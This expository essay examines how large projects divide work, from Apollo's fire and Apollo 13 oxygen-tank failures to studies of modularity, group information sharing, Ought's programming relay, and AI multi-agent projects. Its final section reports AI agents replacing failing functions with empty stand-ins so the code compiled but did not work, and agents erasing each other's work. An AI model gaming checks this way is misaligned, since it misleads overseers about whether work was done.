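Testing could reveal problems that nobody had thought to put in a document. Technicians tested each component before it left the supplier and again before they installed it. They then tested the spacecraft's wiring, its separate subsystems, groups of subsystems, and finally the complete spacecraft with everything running. They repeated many of the tests at the launch site. In the component tests, about 5% of components failed when technicians shook them, and 10.3% failed when exposed to heat and cold, although all had otherwise been ready to install.

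Work on joining the parts continued after each flight. Low listed 38 anomalies on Apollo 10, a successful mission. One was an oscillating temperature in a fuel cell, which makes electricity from hydrogen and oxygen. Engineers from Pratt & Whitney, North American and NASA traced it to small disturbances that could grow when the electrical load was high and the cell was relatively cool. They showed that the oscillations could not grow without limit and wrote a procedure for stopping them. They had about six weeks before the next flight, whereas Low thought a similar research project might have taken more than a year.

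Each spacecraft also had to pass a series of readiness reviews. A contractor's engineer and a NASA manager signed statements that its subsystems were ready. About five weeks before launch, the Apollo programme director chaired a flight readiness review of the whole mission, and senior managers met again two days before launch. To save time, the last acceptance review at the factory looked only at changes made since the first one. A mistake that everybody had accepted years earlier would probably not come up again unless a later problem drew attention to it.

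### The Apollo 204 fire

On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown inside an Apollo spacecraft on its launch pad. A fire broke out in the cabin and killed all three. They were preparing for what would have been the first Apollo flight with astronauts aboard, numbered 204, which NASA later named Apollo 1.

The investigators thought an electrical arc had probably started the fire, though they could not identify the exact source. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, in which materials such as nylon and Velcro burn very quickly. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not pull it open as the fire raised the cabin pressure. The planners had not classified the test as hazardous because the rocket had no fuel in it.

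Each of these choices had a reason. A pure oxygen system was simpler and lighter than one that mixed gases, and in space the pressure would have been about a third as high as on the launch pad. An inward-opening hatch was unlikely to open by accident during a flight. Velcro kept objects from floating around the cabin. Specialists could approve each item against their own requirements, but the danger came from combining them on the launch pad, and no one group was responsible for that combination.

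Some people had seen the danger, including Hilliard Paige, an executive at General Electric. In September 1966 he warned Low's predecessor, Joseph Shea, about fire in a pure oxygen cabin. Shea took the warning seriously but thought NASA had enough margin to keep a fire from starting. General Electric, which the centres had kept from becoming the integrator, had identified the right problem but had no power to make NASA fix it. The fire happened partly because nobody with authority over all the affected parts treated a known danger as urgent enough.

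After the fire, the Apollo 204 Review Board's Spacecraft and Ground Support Equipment Configuration Panel had to establish what equipment was in the spacecraft and how its switches were set just before and during the fire. It also charted the engineering orders released after the spacecraft was delivered. Another panel assembled the records and, according to NASA, wrote a history of the spacecraft's main review and acceptance points. The spacecraft had therefore reached the pad with this danger in it despite going through a long formal process.

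Low took over that April. In *The Spaceships*, he recalls that the two Apollo spacecraft were then "essentially strangers" to him. NASA introduced an outward-opening hatch, removed much of the flammable material and began using a mix of oxygen and nitrogen in the cabin on the ground. It also hired Boeing to help with technical integration across the programme, which was part of the role that the centres had resisted giving General Electric.

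### The oxygen tank on Apollo 13

After the fire, engineers also examined the high-pressure oxygen system in the service module. According to the Apollo 13 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations*, they did not recognize the deficiencies in its tanks. Three years later, one of those tanks nearly killed the crew of Apollo 13.

The tanks held very cold, dense oxygen for the crew to breathe and for the fuel cells. A heater inside each tank kept up the pressure, and two thermostat switches were supposed to turn the heater off at about 80°F. In 1962 North American specified that the tank would use 28-volt direct current, the spacecraft's normal supply, and Beech ordered 28-volt switches from Metals and Controls. North American later designed ground equipment for the launch site that supplied 65 volts, because the higher voltage could pressurize the tank faster.

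In February 1965 North American sent Beech a specification for an improved tank that called for the 65-volt supply. NASA's account of the tank's history shows that Beech sent Metals and Controls a revised specification for the switches that July but did not ask for a higher voltage rating. So the switches in the new tanks were rated for only 30 volts, even though the change in supply would affect them.

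A closed switch could carry the current at 65 volts without damage, but if it started to open, the current would arc across the gap and weld the contacts together. On the ground, technicians had only used the heater when the tank was fairly full, so the cold oxygen had kept the switches closed. The Apollo 13 Review Board notes that essentially identical tanks had worked on every crewed mission from Apollo 7 to Apollo 12. Those successes gave people more confidence in the tank, even though the switches had never had to open in flight.

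The tank that flew on Apollo 13 had another problem. Workers at North American's factory left one bolt in place when they tried to lift the shelf that held the tank. The lifting fixture broke, jolting the tank. Engineers inspected the shelf, repeated some of the tests and later installed it in the Apollo 13 service module. The jolt had probably moved a loosely fitting filling tube inside the tank.

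In March 1970 technicians at the launch site filled the tank for a countdown rehearsal but could not empty it in the normal way, probably because gas was leaking past the displaced tube. They ran the heater for about eight hours to boil the oxygen off, and repeatedly raised and released the pressure. When the switches warmed up enough to open, they welded shut. Parts of the heater tube probably reached about 1,000°F, which severely damaged the insulation on nearby wires.

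The technicians had followed the rules. They had got approval for the new procedure, and the test criteria from Houston allowed them to use 65 to 85 volts for any length of time. They assumed the switches would prevent overheating. The people who wrote the test criteria did not know that the switches could not do this.

The managers who had to decide whether to fly the tank then investigated the wrong danger, the loose tube. They concluded that any short circuit it caused would release too little energy to do serious damage. According to NASA's *Report of Project Management Panel*, the spacecraft manager in Houston and the director of launch operations in Florida had not heard about the jolt or the eight hours of heating, although key people at North American's factory knew about both. The two managers had also received incorrect information about Beech's emptying procedure and about an earlier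 tank that supposedly had the same problem.

People shared much of this information by telephone, and nobody consulted the tank's written history. The officials later said that the missing information could have changed their decision, though none was certain that it would have. But the Review Board concluded that NASA would have replaced the tank if people had known that it had been heated for a long time with failed switches.

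Apollo 13 lifted off on 11 April 1970. According to NASA, the final launch readiness report that morning listed no open problems with the hardware. Nearly 56 hours into the flight, the crew turned on the fans in one of the oxygen tanks at Mission Control's request. Damaged wires short-circuited and their insulation caught fire. The tank failed, and the other one began to leak. The crew lost most of the command and service module's power and had to use the lunar module as a lifeboat to get home.

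People had several chances to find the problem before launch:

| When | Who could have found it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 1965 | Beech, when it revised its switch specification | The new specification kept the old rating |
| March 1966 | NASA, North American and Beech, at the critical design review | Nobody compared the switches with the ground supply |
| Before delivery | Beech and North American, in qualification and acceptance tests | No test made the switches open at 65 volts under load |
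| After the 1967 fire | Engineers examining the oxygen system | They did not recognize the tank's deficiencies |
| March 1970 | Technicians emptying the tank | Nobody checked the heater current, which would have shown that the switches had failed |
| Before launch | Managers deciding whether to fly the tank | They did not consider the long heating |

The missing test was probably the best of these chances. A design review would have required someone to notice the switch rating and know about the ground supply, but a test would have worked even if nobody had known either number. Technicians would only have had to connect the heater to the equipment used at the launch site and let it get warm enough for the switches to open. Beech did check in an oven that the switches opened, but not while they carried the heater's current.

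NASA's management panel found that people had followed the configuration control system closely. The change to 65 volts had gone into a written specification, but nobody traced its effect through Beech to the switch supplier, three contracts away from NASA. The problem at Oak Ridge was similar, since the Army's limit on purified uranium did not account for water. Apollo's technicians were free to ask about the switch rating but had no reason to suspect it was wrong.

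### What Congress knew

The congressional committees that supervised NASA questioned it about Apollo, but they still depended on its officials to tell them about problems in the programme. Late in 1965, when North American was behind schedule and over budget on the spacecraft and the Saturn V's second stage, Phillips took a team to review the company's work. On 19 December he sent its president, Lee Atwood, a severe letter and the team's detailed criticisms of its management, costs and workmanship, but NASA did not tell the committees about either.

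The review became public because of the fire. At a Senate hearing on 27 February 1967, Senator Walter Mondale of Minnesota asked about a report by Phillips. NASA's witnesses did not confirm that it existed, and NASA's head, James Webb, apparently had not known of it. NASA later described the documents as notes from a management review, and Webb resisted releasing them because he thought it would discourage frank exchanges with contractors. Congressman William Ryan of New York obtained a copy and released it that April.

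Congress then questioned NASA about more than the cause of the fire. According to NASA's record, the chairman of the accident board attended a House hearing on 9 May and a Senate hearing on 10 May about how the agency would respond to the board's report. In January 1968 the Senate committee concluded that the problems Phillips had found did not lead to the fire, but that NASA should still have told it about them. Mondale went further, criticizing the agency for evasiveness.

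Earlier disclosure might not have saved the astronauts, since Phillips was mainly concerned with schedule, cost and quality, not the risk of fire in pure oxygen. But it was still a failure of oversight that Congress kept funding the programme without knowing how serious its director considered the problems at its main spacecraft contractor.

Stimson had put off Truman's inquiry with a telephone call, but Webb could only delay the release of Phillips's criticisms. Apollo's existence was public knowledge, and some journalists and members of Congress already knew about North American's work and could ask further questions.

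NASA kept control of integration throughout. Low's board resolved conflicts within the spacecraft, panels from the centres handled the boundaries between their work, and headquarters settled the remaining disputes. These officials also had to meet Kennedy's deadline, which gave them a reason to accept a questionable part. Safety and quality staff could report problems separately, but they worked for NASA or its contractors. Because the programme was open, the integrators could consult more people, including the astronauts who would use the equipment, but they were still not independent judges of their own programme.

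After the fire, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to provide an outside view. By 1970 the panel had reviewed parts of NASA's safety programme, but according to NASA, neither its work nor the agency's own audits had found anything significant about the tank on Apollo 13. A part-time panel of outsiders was unlikely to discover the rating of one switch in a spacecraft with so many components. It had a better chance of judging whether NASA was investigating an accident properly, and after Apollo 13 it began a separate assessment of the Review Board's findings.

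Congress received those findings quickly. In the U.S. Congress's record of a House hearing, a NASA witness says he had received the board's report only the day before and was still waiting for the safety panel's assessment. NASA had already postponed the next Moon landing, and he told the committee that the new date was also subject to review. The U.S. Congress's record of a Senate hearing on 30 June lists illustrations of the thermostat switch and the damaged wires.

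## What kinds of work can be divided among people who do not see the whole?

The people who stored uranium at Oak Ridge and the technicians who emptied Apollo 13's oxygen tank made similar mistakes by following rules whose safety depended on a false assumption about another part of the project. Yet both programmes also divided an enormous amount of work without this problem. Researchers who study organizations, software and group discussion have tried to explain why some work divides well and other work does not, and a few have run experiments.

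### Two watchmakers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Herbert Simon, 1962) uses a story about two watchmakers to explain one advantage of dividing work. Tempus and Hora both make watches with about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora first makes pieces of ten parts each, then joins ten of these into a larger piece, and ten of the larger pieces into a watch. Finished pieces stay together when he puts them down, so when the phone rings he loses only his work on the current piece.

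Suppose there is a 1% chance that the phone will ring while either man is adding a part. Tempus has to add 1,000 parts in a row without a call, and his chance of doing so on any one attempt is 0.99^1000, or about 43 in a million. If p is the chance of an interruption at each step, the average number of steps someone needs in order to complete n in a row is

(1/(1 − p)^n − 1) / p

For Tempus, this comes to about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora only needs ten steps in a row, which takes 10.6 steps on average. He does this 111 times, for a hundred small pieces, ten larger ones and the watch itself, so his total is about 1,170 steps. Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long.

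Simon's own estimate is about 4,000 times. He used a shortcut that counts five parts for each of Hora's attempts, roughly what Hora loses when the phone interrupts him. But nine out of ten of his attempts succeed and use all ten parts. The correction does not affect Simon's point.

Hora's method also adds work. He has to put 1,110 things in place, because he joins his finished pieces as well as the original parts. If the phone never rang, Tempus would finish first. By the same formula, Hora finishes first only if calls interrupt them more than about once every 5,000 parts.

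The phone call could stand for anything that ruins unfinished work, such as a resignation on the construction site at Hanford or an AI system's mistake that makes the rest of an attempt useless. But Simon's arithmetic holds only if finished pieces are sound. The oxygen tank on Apollo 13 was a finished piece that had passed its tests with the wrong switches inside. Hora's method would not help with such a fault, because he would build the faulty piece into the watch.

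Simon's other example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tried combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective, so that each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time, in about 50 tries each, or 500 in all. The thief knows from each click that part of the problem is solved.

A calutron operator could tell from her meter whether she had set the knobs correctly. The scientists working on implosion often lacked such clear feedback. If a test explosion crushed the metal unevenly, they knew that something was wrong, but not necessarily which part of the design to change.

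### Rooms and cubicles

To divide a job as Hora did, someone has to find pieces that have little to do with one another. Simon illustrates such pieces with another example, a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Thick walls separate its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature.

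Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Each room's temperature changes almost independently over a short time. The rooms affect one another over longer periods, but only through their average temperatures. Once temperatures have evened out among the cubicles in each room, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how temperatures in the building will change.

The mathematical version is a table showing how quickly heat flows between each pair of cubicles. If cubicles in the same room are listed together, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and the numbers outside the blocks are zero or very small. How small they must be depends on how good an approximation is needed. Simon admits that very few of all imaginable systems have this property, but he thinks many real ones do, including organizations in which most people deal mainly with a few colleagues.

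The uranium plants at Oak Ridge fit this description quite well. When Robert Thornton's group at Y-12 redesigned its collecting pockets, the only number it needed from the diffusion plant was the enrichment of the incoming uranium, which served the same purpose as the thermometer reading in Simon's example.

But whether a job is nearly decomposable depends on every effect that could cross the boundaries between its parts, including any that the person who drew the boundaries did not think of. The storerooms at Oak Ridge could be treated as separate when counting boxes, but neutrons could pass through the walls between them.

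Good boundaries between tasks reduce the number of pairs of people who need to talk. Frederick Brooks, who wrote about managing large software projects, gave the number of possible pairs among n people as n(n − 1)/2. Ten people form 45 pairs, a hundred form 4,950, and Apollo's 400,000 workers formed about 80 billion.

If the hundred people instead work in ten groups of ten, and one person in each group deals with the other groups, there are 45 pairs inside each group and 45 among the ten representatives, or 495 in all. The grouping removes nine tenths of the links. Brooks's count assumes the worst case, in which every pair has something to discuss, so the real saving would usually be smaller. Grouping also helps only if the groups match the way the work divides. If a decision in one group often affects somebody three groups away, the people involved need to talk, and the representatives have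 to recognize that.

### Two ways to divide one program

Choosing where to put the boundaries is separate from choosing how many to have. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, the computer scientist David Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a small program into parts, or modules. The program takes lines of text and makes new versions of each by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. From "cold oxygen tank" it would make "oxygen tank cold" and "tank cold oxygen". It then prints all the versions of all the lines in alphabetical order. A good programmer could write it in a week or two, but Parnas treated it as a large project with a team for each module.

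The usual approach, he thought, was to make each step a module. One module reads the text, another makes the rotated lines, another alphabetizes them and another prints them. But all of these modules work directly on the same stored text, so the people writing them all have to know exactly how the computer stores it.

Parnas instead began with the design decisions that were likely to change and gave each one its own module. For example, a single module stores the text. The others can retrieve a character by its line, word and position, but nothing in them depends on how the text is stored. He called this information hiding. The table shows which modules a programmer would have to rewrite if a decision changed.

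| Decision that might change | Division by steps | Division by decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the text in memory at once | Every module | Text storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | Every module | Text storage |
| Keeping an index of the rotated lines instead of copies | Rotation, alphabetizing and output | Rotation |
| Alphabetizing the whole list in advance | Alphabetizing and output | Alphabetizing |

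The two versions could use the same algorithms and even run as identical code, but they differ in what each programmer has to know. If the work is divided by steps, the teams have to agree on detailed storage formats before any of them can start, and Parnas expected reaching that agreement to be a major part of the work. With the other division, they mostly have to agree on a few function names and the information to supply with each.

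Parnas acknowledges that his version would run more slowly unless programmers had special tools, because the modules call on one another so often. He also found a mistake in his design. The interface fixed the order of the rotated lines unnecessarily, which ruled out some simpler ways of writing the program. He had used the method successfully in undergraduate projects and one earlier piece of software, so his case rests mainly on reasoning and a few small examples.

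The shunts on the meters at Y-12 worked in a similar way, since the uranium could change without the operators being retrained. The shunts also helped keep the work secret. Groves used compartmentalization to limit what each worker could find out, whereas Parnas used information hiding to limit what each piece of work depends on. A programmer on Parnas's project can read the code in another module as long as she doesn't write anything that relies on its details, so she has a chance of finding anything important that the interface leaves out. An operator at Y-12 might have lost her job for looking for missing information.

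### Why integrators need to know more than they make

In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) studied aircraft engine control systems and concluded that a company which combines many technologies needs more knowledge than its own manufacturing requires. In that industry, even a good interface did not save the integrator from having to learn how each part works.

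They give two reasons. The technologies in an engine develop at different speeds, so parts that once worked together can become incompatible. The parts of a finished product also affect each other in ways nobody can fully predict. A company that understands the parts it buys can notice these problems and coordinate its suppliers, which leaves the suppliers free to specialize.

Prencipe's *Breadth and depth of technological capabilities in CoPS* describes how engine makers responded when the technology behind control systems changed. They invested in the new fields themselves and built links with universities and specialist suppliers. They also kept a detailed understanding of how components worked inside, which they needed to specify, assess, test and integrate components that other companies made. A buyer who understood only the interface could check whether a component met its specification,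 but would find it much harder to tell that the specification itself was out of date, which is roughly what happened with the switches in Apollo's oxygen tanks.

In *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks*, Brusoni (2001) uses laptops to illustrate how components improve at different speeds. At the time, processors had improved so much faster than batteries that a laptop with ample computing power could barely run for the length of a transatlantic flight. Somebody had to design the computer around that difference, even though neither part was defective.

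The paper also discusses Fujitsu, which made hard disk drives. While drive designs were stable, Fujitsu and its competitors bought many components from outside suppliers. A new kind of magnetic head then changed how the components affected one another, and Fujitsu adapted best. Unlike its competitors, it had kept researching whole drives and components it no longer made.

In *Unpacking the Black Box of Modularity*, Brusoni (2001) uses evidence from aircraft engines and chemical plants to argue that even when a product is modular, somebody has to actively manage the coordination, and the firms that do so need to understand more fields than they work in. Other researchers had expected modular products to lead to modular organizations. Once engineers had standardized the interfaces, they thought, some firms could make the parts and others could combine them, with each buying whatever knowledge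 it lacked.

These studies cover only a few industries, and the Fujitsu example covers one company during one technological change. The opposing view may well be right for products whose interfaces hardly change, such as standard screws. It is less convincing for the first atomic bomb or the first lunar lander, where people were still discovering how the parts affected each other. When Oppenheimer proposed feeding slightly enriched uranium into Y-12, he was acting as an integrator, using knowledge of a machine that his own laboratory did not run.

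### Facts that only one person has

Even an integrator with broad knowledge depends on other people to report what they know. Groups are surprisingly bad at this, even when their members are free to talk. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked university students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each candidate's profile had sixteen facts. Candidate A had eight positive facts and four negative ones, while B and C had four of each. The rest were neutral. Other students had rated the facts beforehand, so A was the best candidate by the standards of people like the participants.

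The students met in groups of four. In some groups, every member read the full profiles, and 83% of those groups chose A. In others, each member read only part of each profile, though the four together had all the facts. In one version, each student saw two of A's eight positive facts and all four of its negative ones, along with all four of B's positive facts and only one of its negative ones. Each student therefore had reason to prefer B, but the group would have found that A was better if its members had pooled what they had read.

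The groups tended to choose whichever candidate had the most support before the discussion. Tests of what members remembered afterwards suggested that the discussion had preserved their distorted impressions of the candidates instead of correcting them.

Probability explains part of this. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know then has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7^4 ≈ 0.76), compared with 30% for a fact that only one person knows. Stasser and Titus also expected people to mention facts that supported the candidate they already preferred, which would make the problem worse.

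Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found the same habit in groups of three that had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The researchers gave half of the information to everyone and divided the other half among the members. The groups spent more of their discussion on the facts that everyone had, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed the facts that a single member held.

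The participants in these experiments were students with little at stake, and an engineer who knows that she is the only expert on switches in the room may be quicker to speak. But the experiments help to explain why Apollo's openness was not enough. Before Apollo 13 flew, some people in the programme knew that the oxygen tank had been jolted at the factory and heated for a long time at the launch site. Key managers who decided to fly it did not know, although nobody had forbidden anyone to tell them. The colloquium at Los Alamos had a better method, because speakers asked for help, which gave people a reason to mention something that only they knew.

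### Programming in ten-minute turns

The students in these experiments had to combine facts. Ought, a research organization, tested whether people could solve a harder problem when each of them worked on it only briefly. This question is relevant to AI systems that do a short task and stop.

Between September and November 2018, Ought recruited 103 programmers to solve mathematical problems in relay. One simple problem was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each problem would take one of these programmers 20 to 90 minutes alone. In the relay, each player had ten minutes with a document of notes and a shared program, then passed both to someone who had not seen any of the earlier work.

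In 48 hours of total work, the players started 40 problems and solved four. Some problems got less of a chance than others, since only 25 had chains of more than five players. The relay went well on some problems. On one, players quickly built on one another's work and got the right answer. On another, the group's answer was off by only about 0.00000001.

The longest chain had 41 players and never solved its problem. One line of the program mishandled the first digit of a number, and it was still there when the last player finished. Ought thought this bug probably contributed to the failure. By then the program was too long for anyone to study in full in ten minutes.

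One player said he made the most progress when the notes gave a clear next step. One problem needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, and he could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. On other problems he found ten pages of notes and spent his whole turn reading them. Some players began labeling their notes to show what could be skipped. Others spent their turns tidying the notes and listing next steps.

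The relay players were in some ways like Tempus. Their code survived from one turn to the next, but their understanding of it was lost every ten minutes, and the next player had to rebuild it. The bug was also a kind of fault that Simon's story leaves out, because dozens of people kept adding to an unsound piece. A test of that piece might have caught the bug, though someone would have had to use a turn to write the test.

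Ought concluded only that inexperienced players were probably less efficient in relay than alone on this type of problem. It had not rigorously compared them with people working alone, and it thought that players might improve with experience. On average, each player worked for only 28 minutes in total, or fewer than three turns. The project's leader later said that the results did not settle the larger question, because the problems, the teams or the software could have been at fault.

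### Wentworth's objection

The relay was meant to inform a proposal for building safe AI, in which an AI system that has learned to imitate a person has only a short time to answer a question. It can pass smaller questions to copies of itself, which can divide their questions in the same way. Supporters like the proposal because it is much easier to show an AI system how a person works for ten minutes than for ten years. If enough short pieces of work can be combined into a good answer, the copies together might solve problems that no single person could.

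In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, attacked this idea in an essay that he described as deliberately one-sided. He accepted that people can divide some problems, as factories do every day, but objected that the plan requires them to divide nearly all problems. Someone would have to keep splitting the problem of making advanced AI safe into smaller parts until every piece was short. A single piece that nobody could split without losing something important might make the whole plan fail.

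A rough calculation shows why this worried him. If a plan has 100 subproblems and each independently has a 99% chance of being divisible, the chance that all of them are divisible is only about 37%.

Wentworth thought ordinary business showed how common such pieces are. He expected a business owner who was also a legal expert to get a better contract than an owner who knew what she wanted and a lawyer who knew the law could write together. An engineer who joined the discussion said that when he designed equipment, the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change the software, and a problem with a chip sometimes disappeared when he realised that the customer needed something slightly different. He thought ten people could design a complicated device because they explained things to each other constantly, but that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not.

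Wentworth also cited Ought's relay as evidence. He had heard from a participant that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem alone. Ought's own account is less discouraging, because it includes cases where players built on each other's work. Before the relay, one researcher who disagreed with Wentworth had predicted that it would go badly. He expected one of the harder problems to take more than fifty times as long as it would take him alone, but said he would have been more hopeful about thirty-minute turns.

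Several people replied that companies are a poor guide to what copies of one AI system could do. Employees want promotions, credit and bigger budgets. One critic pointed out that economists attribute much of the waste in organizations to people's different interests, so most of that waste should disappear if everybody wanted the same thing. Copies of one system might come much closer to wanting the same thing than people do.

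Wentworth did not think different interests were the main problem. He had worked at companies where about twenty people mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant gave a supporting example from his shared house, where the housemates spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating rules about who could do what. They trusted each other to be honest, but they struggled to know how much each activity mattered to somebody else. Eventually they agreed that anyone could take a risk by paying the others a set price for it, and most of the negotiation stopped.

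The experiments by Stasser and Titus support Wentworth on this point. The students in each group had no obvious reason to mislead one another, yet they failed to share what they knew. The people storing uranium at Oak Ridge did not want an accident either. The Europa rocket, however, suffered badly because governments withheld information from each other. Shared goals would probably prevent that kind of failure but not the others.

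The critics' other main argument was that an organization has to teach a complicated procedure to every new person. If the procedure takes ten hours to learn, teaching 100,000 people takes a million hours. With copies of one AI system, someone can work out the procedure once and use it in every copy. The relay players had no such procedure, and the researcher who had predicted their trouble thought they might have done much better if they had designed one together beforehand.

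Wentworth accepted this argument. But if the plan depended on a better procedure, he said, its supporters should make that procedure central to their proposals and test it on people straight away. He was less convinced that an enormous number of copies might succeed where a smaller organization would fail, because in his experience organizations get worse as they grow. He also worried that when thousands of copies pass their conclusions upwards, a persuasive but wrong argument could be more likely to reach the top than a dull, correct one, even if every copy is trying to help.

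The replies make the comparison with companies less damaging, but they do not show that every problem can be divided. The Manhattan Project suggests that a project can go ahead even if part of it cannot be. Nobody could split the design of the implosion bomb into jobs for people who knew nothing about it, so Groves and Oppenheimer kept that work together at Los Alamos and let the people there talk to one another. The rest of the project could still be divided.

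Wentworth's objection is therefore strongest against plans in which every task has to be short. Drexler's bounded tasks have to end, but one could last for months and draw on a great deal of information. Larger tasks bring back some of the worry that made small ones attractive, because a system that understands more of the work could do more with that understanding. People have now tried dividing real projects among AI agents, and we can learn from those experiments how large the tasks need to be.

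### Conditions for dividing work

Taken together, the theory, the experiments and the two programmes suggest that people who do not see the whole can do their parts well when:

- somebody can check each piece as it is finished, without waiting to see whether the whole thing works;
- few effects cross the boundaries between pieces, and the people who drew the boundaries know about the dangerous ones;
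- a change inside one piece usually leaves the instructions for the others alone;
- a newcomer can understand a piece in much less time than it takes to do it;
- a worker who knows something unusual has a way to find out that it matters to someone else;
- an integrator understands how the pieces work as well as how they meet, and has the authority to redraw the boundaries;
- any piece that will not split can go to people who have the time and knowledge to do it whole.

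## What have AI systems built so far from many small tasks?

Since 2025, AI systems have worked through far longer chains of small tasks than Ought's relay players. Two of the clearest successes are solving a puzzle of more than a million moves and translating a half-million-line computer program. In both, people could say in advance what a correct result would be and check for it mechanically. Results have been much less impressive where nobody could do that.

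Large language models (LLMs) do the work in these projects. They are AI systems that read and write text, including program code. A call is a single request to a model, and it includes nothing from earlier calls unless somebody supplies it. An agent is a model that can also use tools, such as a web search or a code editor, and act on the results over many steps.

### A puzzle of a million moves

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575. In 2025 researchers found that the best LLMs usually managed five or six disks and failed almost every time with more.

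In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got a small, cheap model to solve the twenty-disk puzzle without a mistake. They used separate model calls for each move. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It had to return one move and the resulting position, which a script passed to the next step. The next move depends on nothing else about the earlier ones, so the puzzle has an almost perfect interface between tasks.

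Dividing the puzzle was not enough to solve it reliably. If each call is right 99.9% of the time, the chance of getting every move right is about 36% for ten disks but less than 1 in 10^455 for twenty. With twenty disks, more than a thousand of the roughly one million moves would be wrong on average, and every call after the first error would start from a wrong position.

The researchers therefore had the calls vote. For each move, they kept collecting answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes, with k set at 3. If the first three calls agreed, that settled the move. If one of the three disagreed, the count stood at 2–1 and the leading answer needed at least two more votes. In the worst case, all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer. If each call is right with probability p, the vote then picks the right move with probability

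p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With calls that are right 99.9% of the time, this gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The formula assumes that every move is equally hard and that calls err independently, but neither was quite true. A few positions caused far more errors than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took eighteen rounds of voting. The researchers also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models process), because such answers tended to appear when the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding both kinds of answer reduced the number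 of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The voting is also why the tasks had to be so small. If each call made a long series of moves, two calls would agree only if both got the whole series right. Even if the model were just as accurate on each move, making 1,000 moves per call would nearly double the cost of a reliable solution, by the researchers' cost formula, and making 10,000 moves per call would multiply it by more than 10,000.

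Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If each call had a 40% chance of being right and all the wrong calls made the same mistake, the vote would be right only about 23% of the time. The staff who stored uranium at Oak Ridge would have voted for their unsafe rule, because they all lacked the same fact about water.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and defined each step in advance as one move. They distinguish having an insight from executing a plan, and say they tested only execution. They also acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle. The model's role was much like that of the calutron operators at Y-12, who followed a procedure that somebody else had already tested.

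In *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, Kar and Kumar (2025) object that in real work nobody knows beforehand how best to divide a task into steps, and that sampling so many answers is expensive. They were promoting their own method, but the first objection is sound. Meyerson and colleagues themselves say that how to find a good division automatically is an open question. In early experiments, they had models split multiplication problems into simpler ones and vote on the splits, and they describe the results as promising.

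### The translation of Bun

Bun is a tool for running and building JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves when the program no longer needs it. Mistakes in doing this caused crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes when it turns source code into a program that a computer can run. In May 2026 Sumner had AI agents translate all of Bun, 535,496 lines excluding comments, into Rust in 11 days.

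The fullest account is Sumner's (2026) *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. He has an interest in the result because the AI company Anthropic owns Bun and employs him. He used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude model and puts the cost of the rewrite at around $165,000 at the company's listed prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, but nobody has tested this.

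Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's common patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then traced how the program used each data field to work out how long each piece of memory had to last, and recorded the answers in a table. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

Sumner ran about 50 workflows, or scripted loops. Typically, one agent did a task, at least two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once. The agent translating a file had the original Zig code, the guide and the table. In the examples he gives, the reviewer saw only the change and was told to assume it was wrong.

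One reviewer found a mistake that the compiler had accepted. The new code passed a block of memory to a library that would finish using it a moment later, but Rust would have freed the memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and tried to free it again.

Sumner withheld the first agent's reasoning from the reviewers so they would judge the code independently. Unlike Groves's compartments, this was meant to expose mistakes. A reviewer who knows less than the author can be more useful, as long as the author had everything the job required.

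The work ran into problems that people who manage others would recognize. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing one copy of the code began to set aside, restore and erase each other's unfinished work, so Sumner banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for all the parts to compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. The code then compiled, but the program would not work. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

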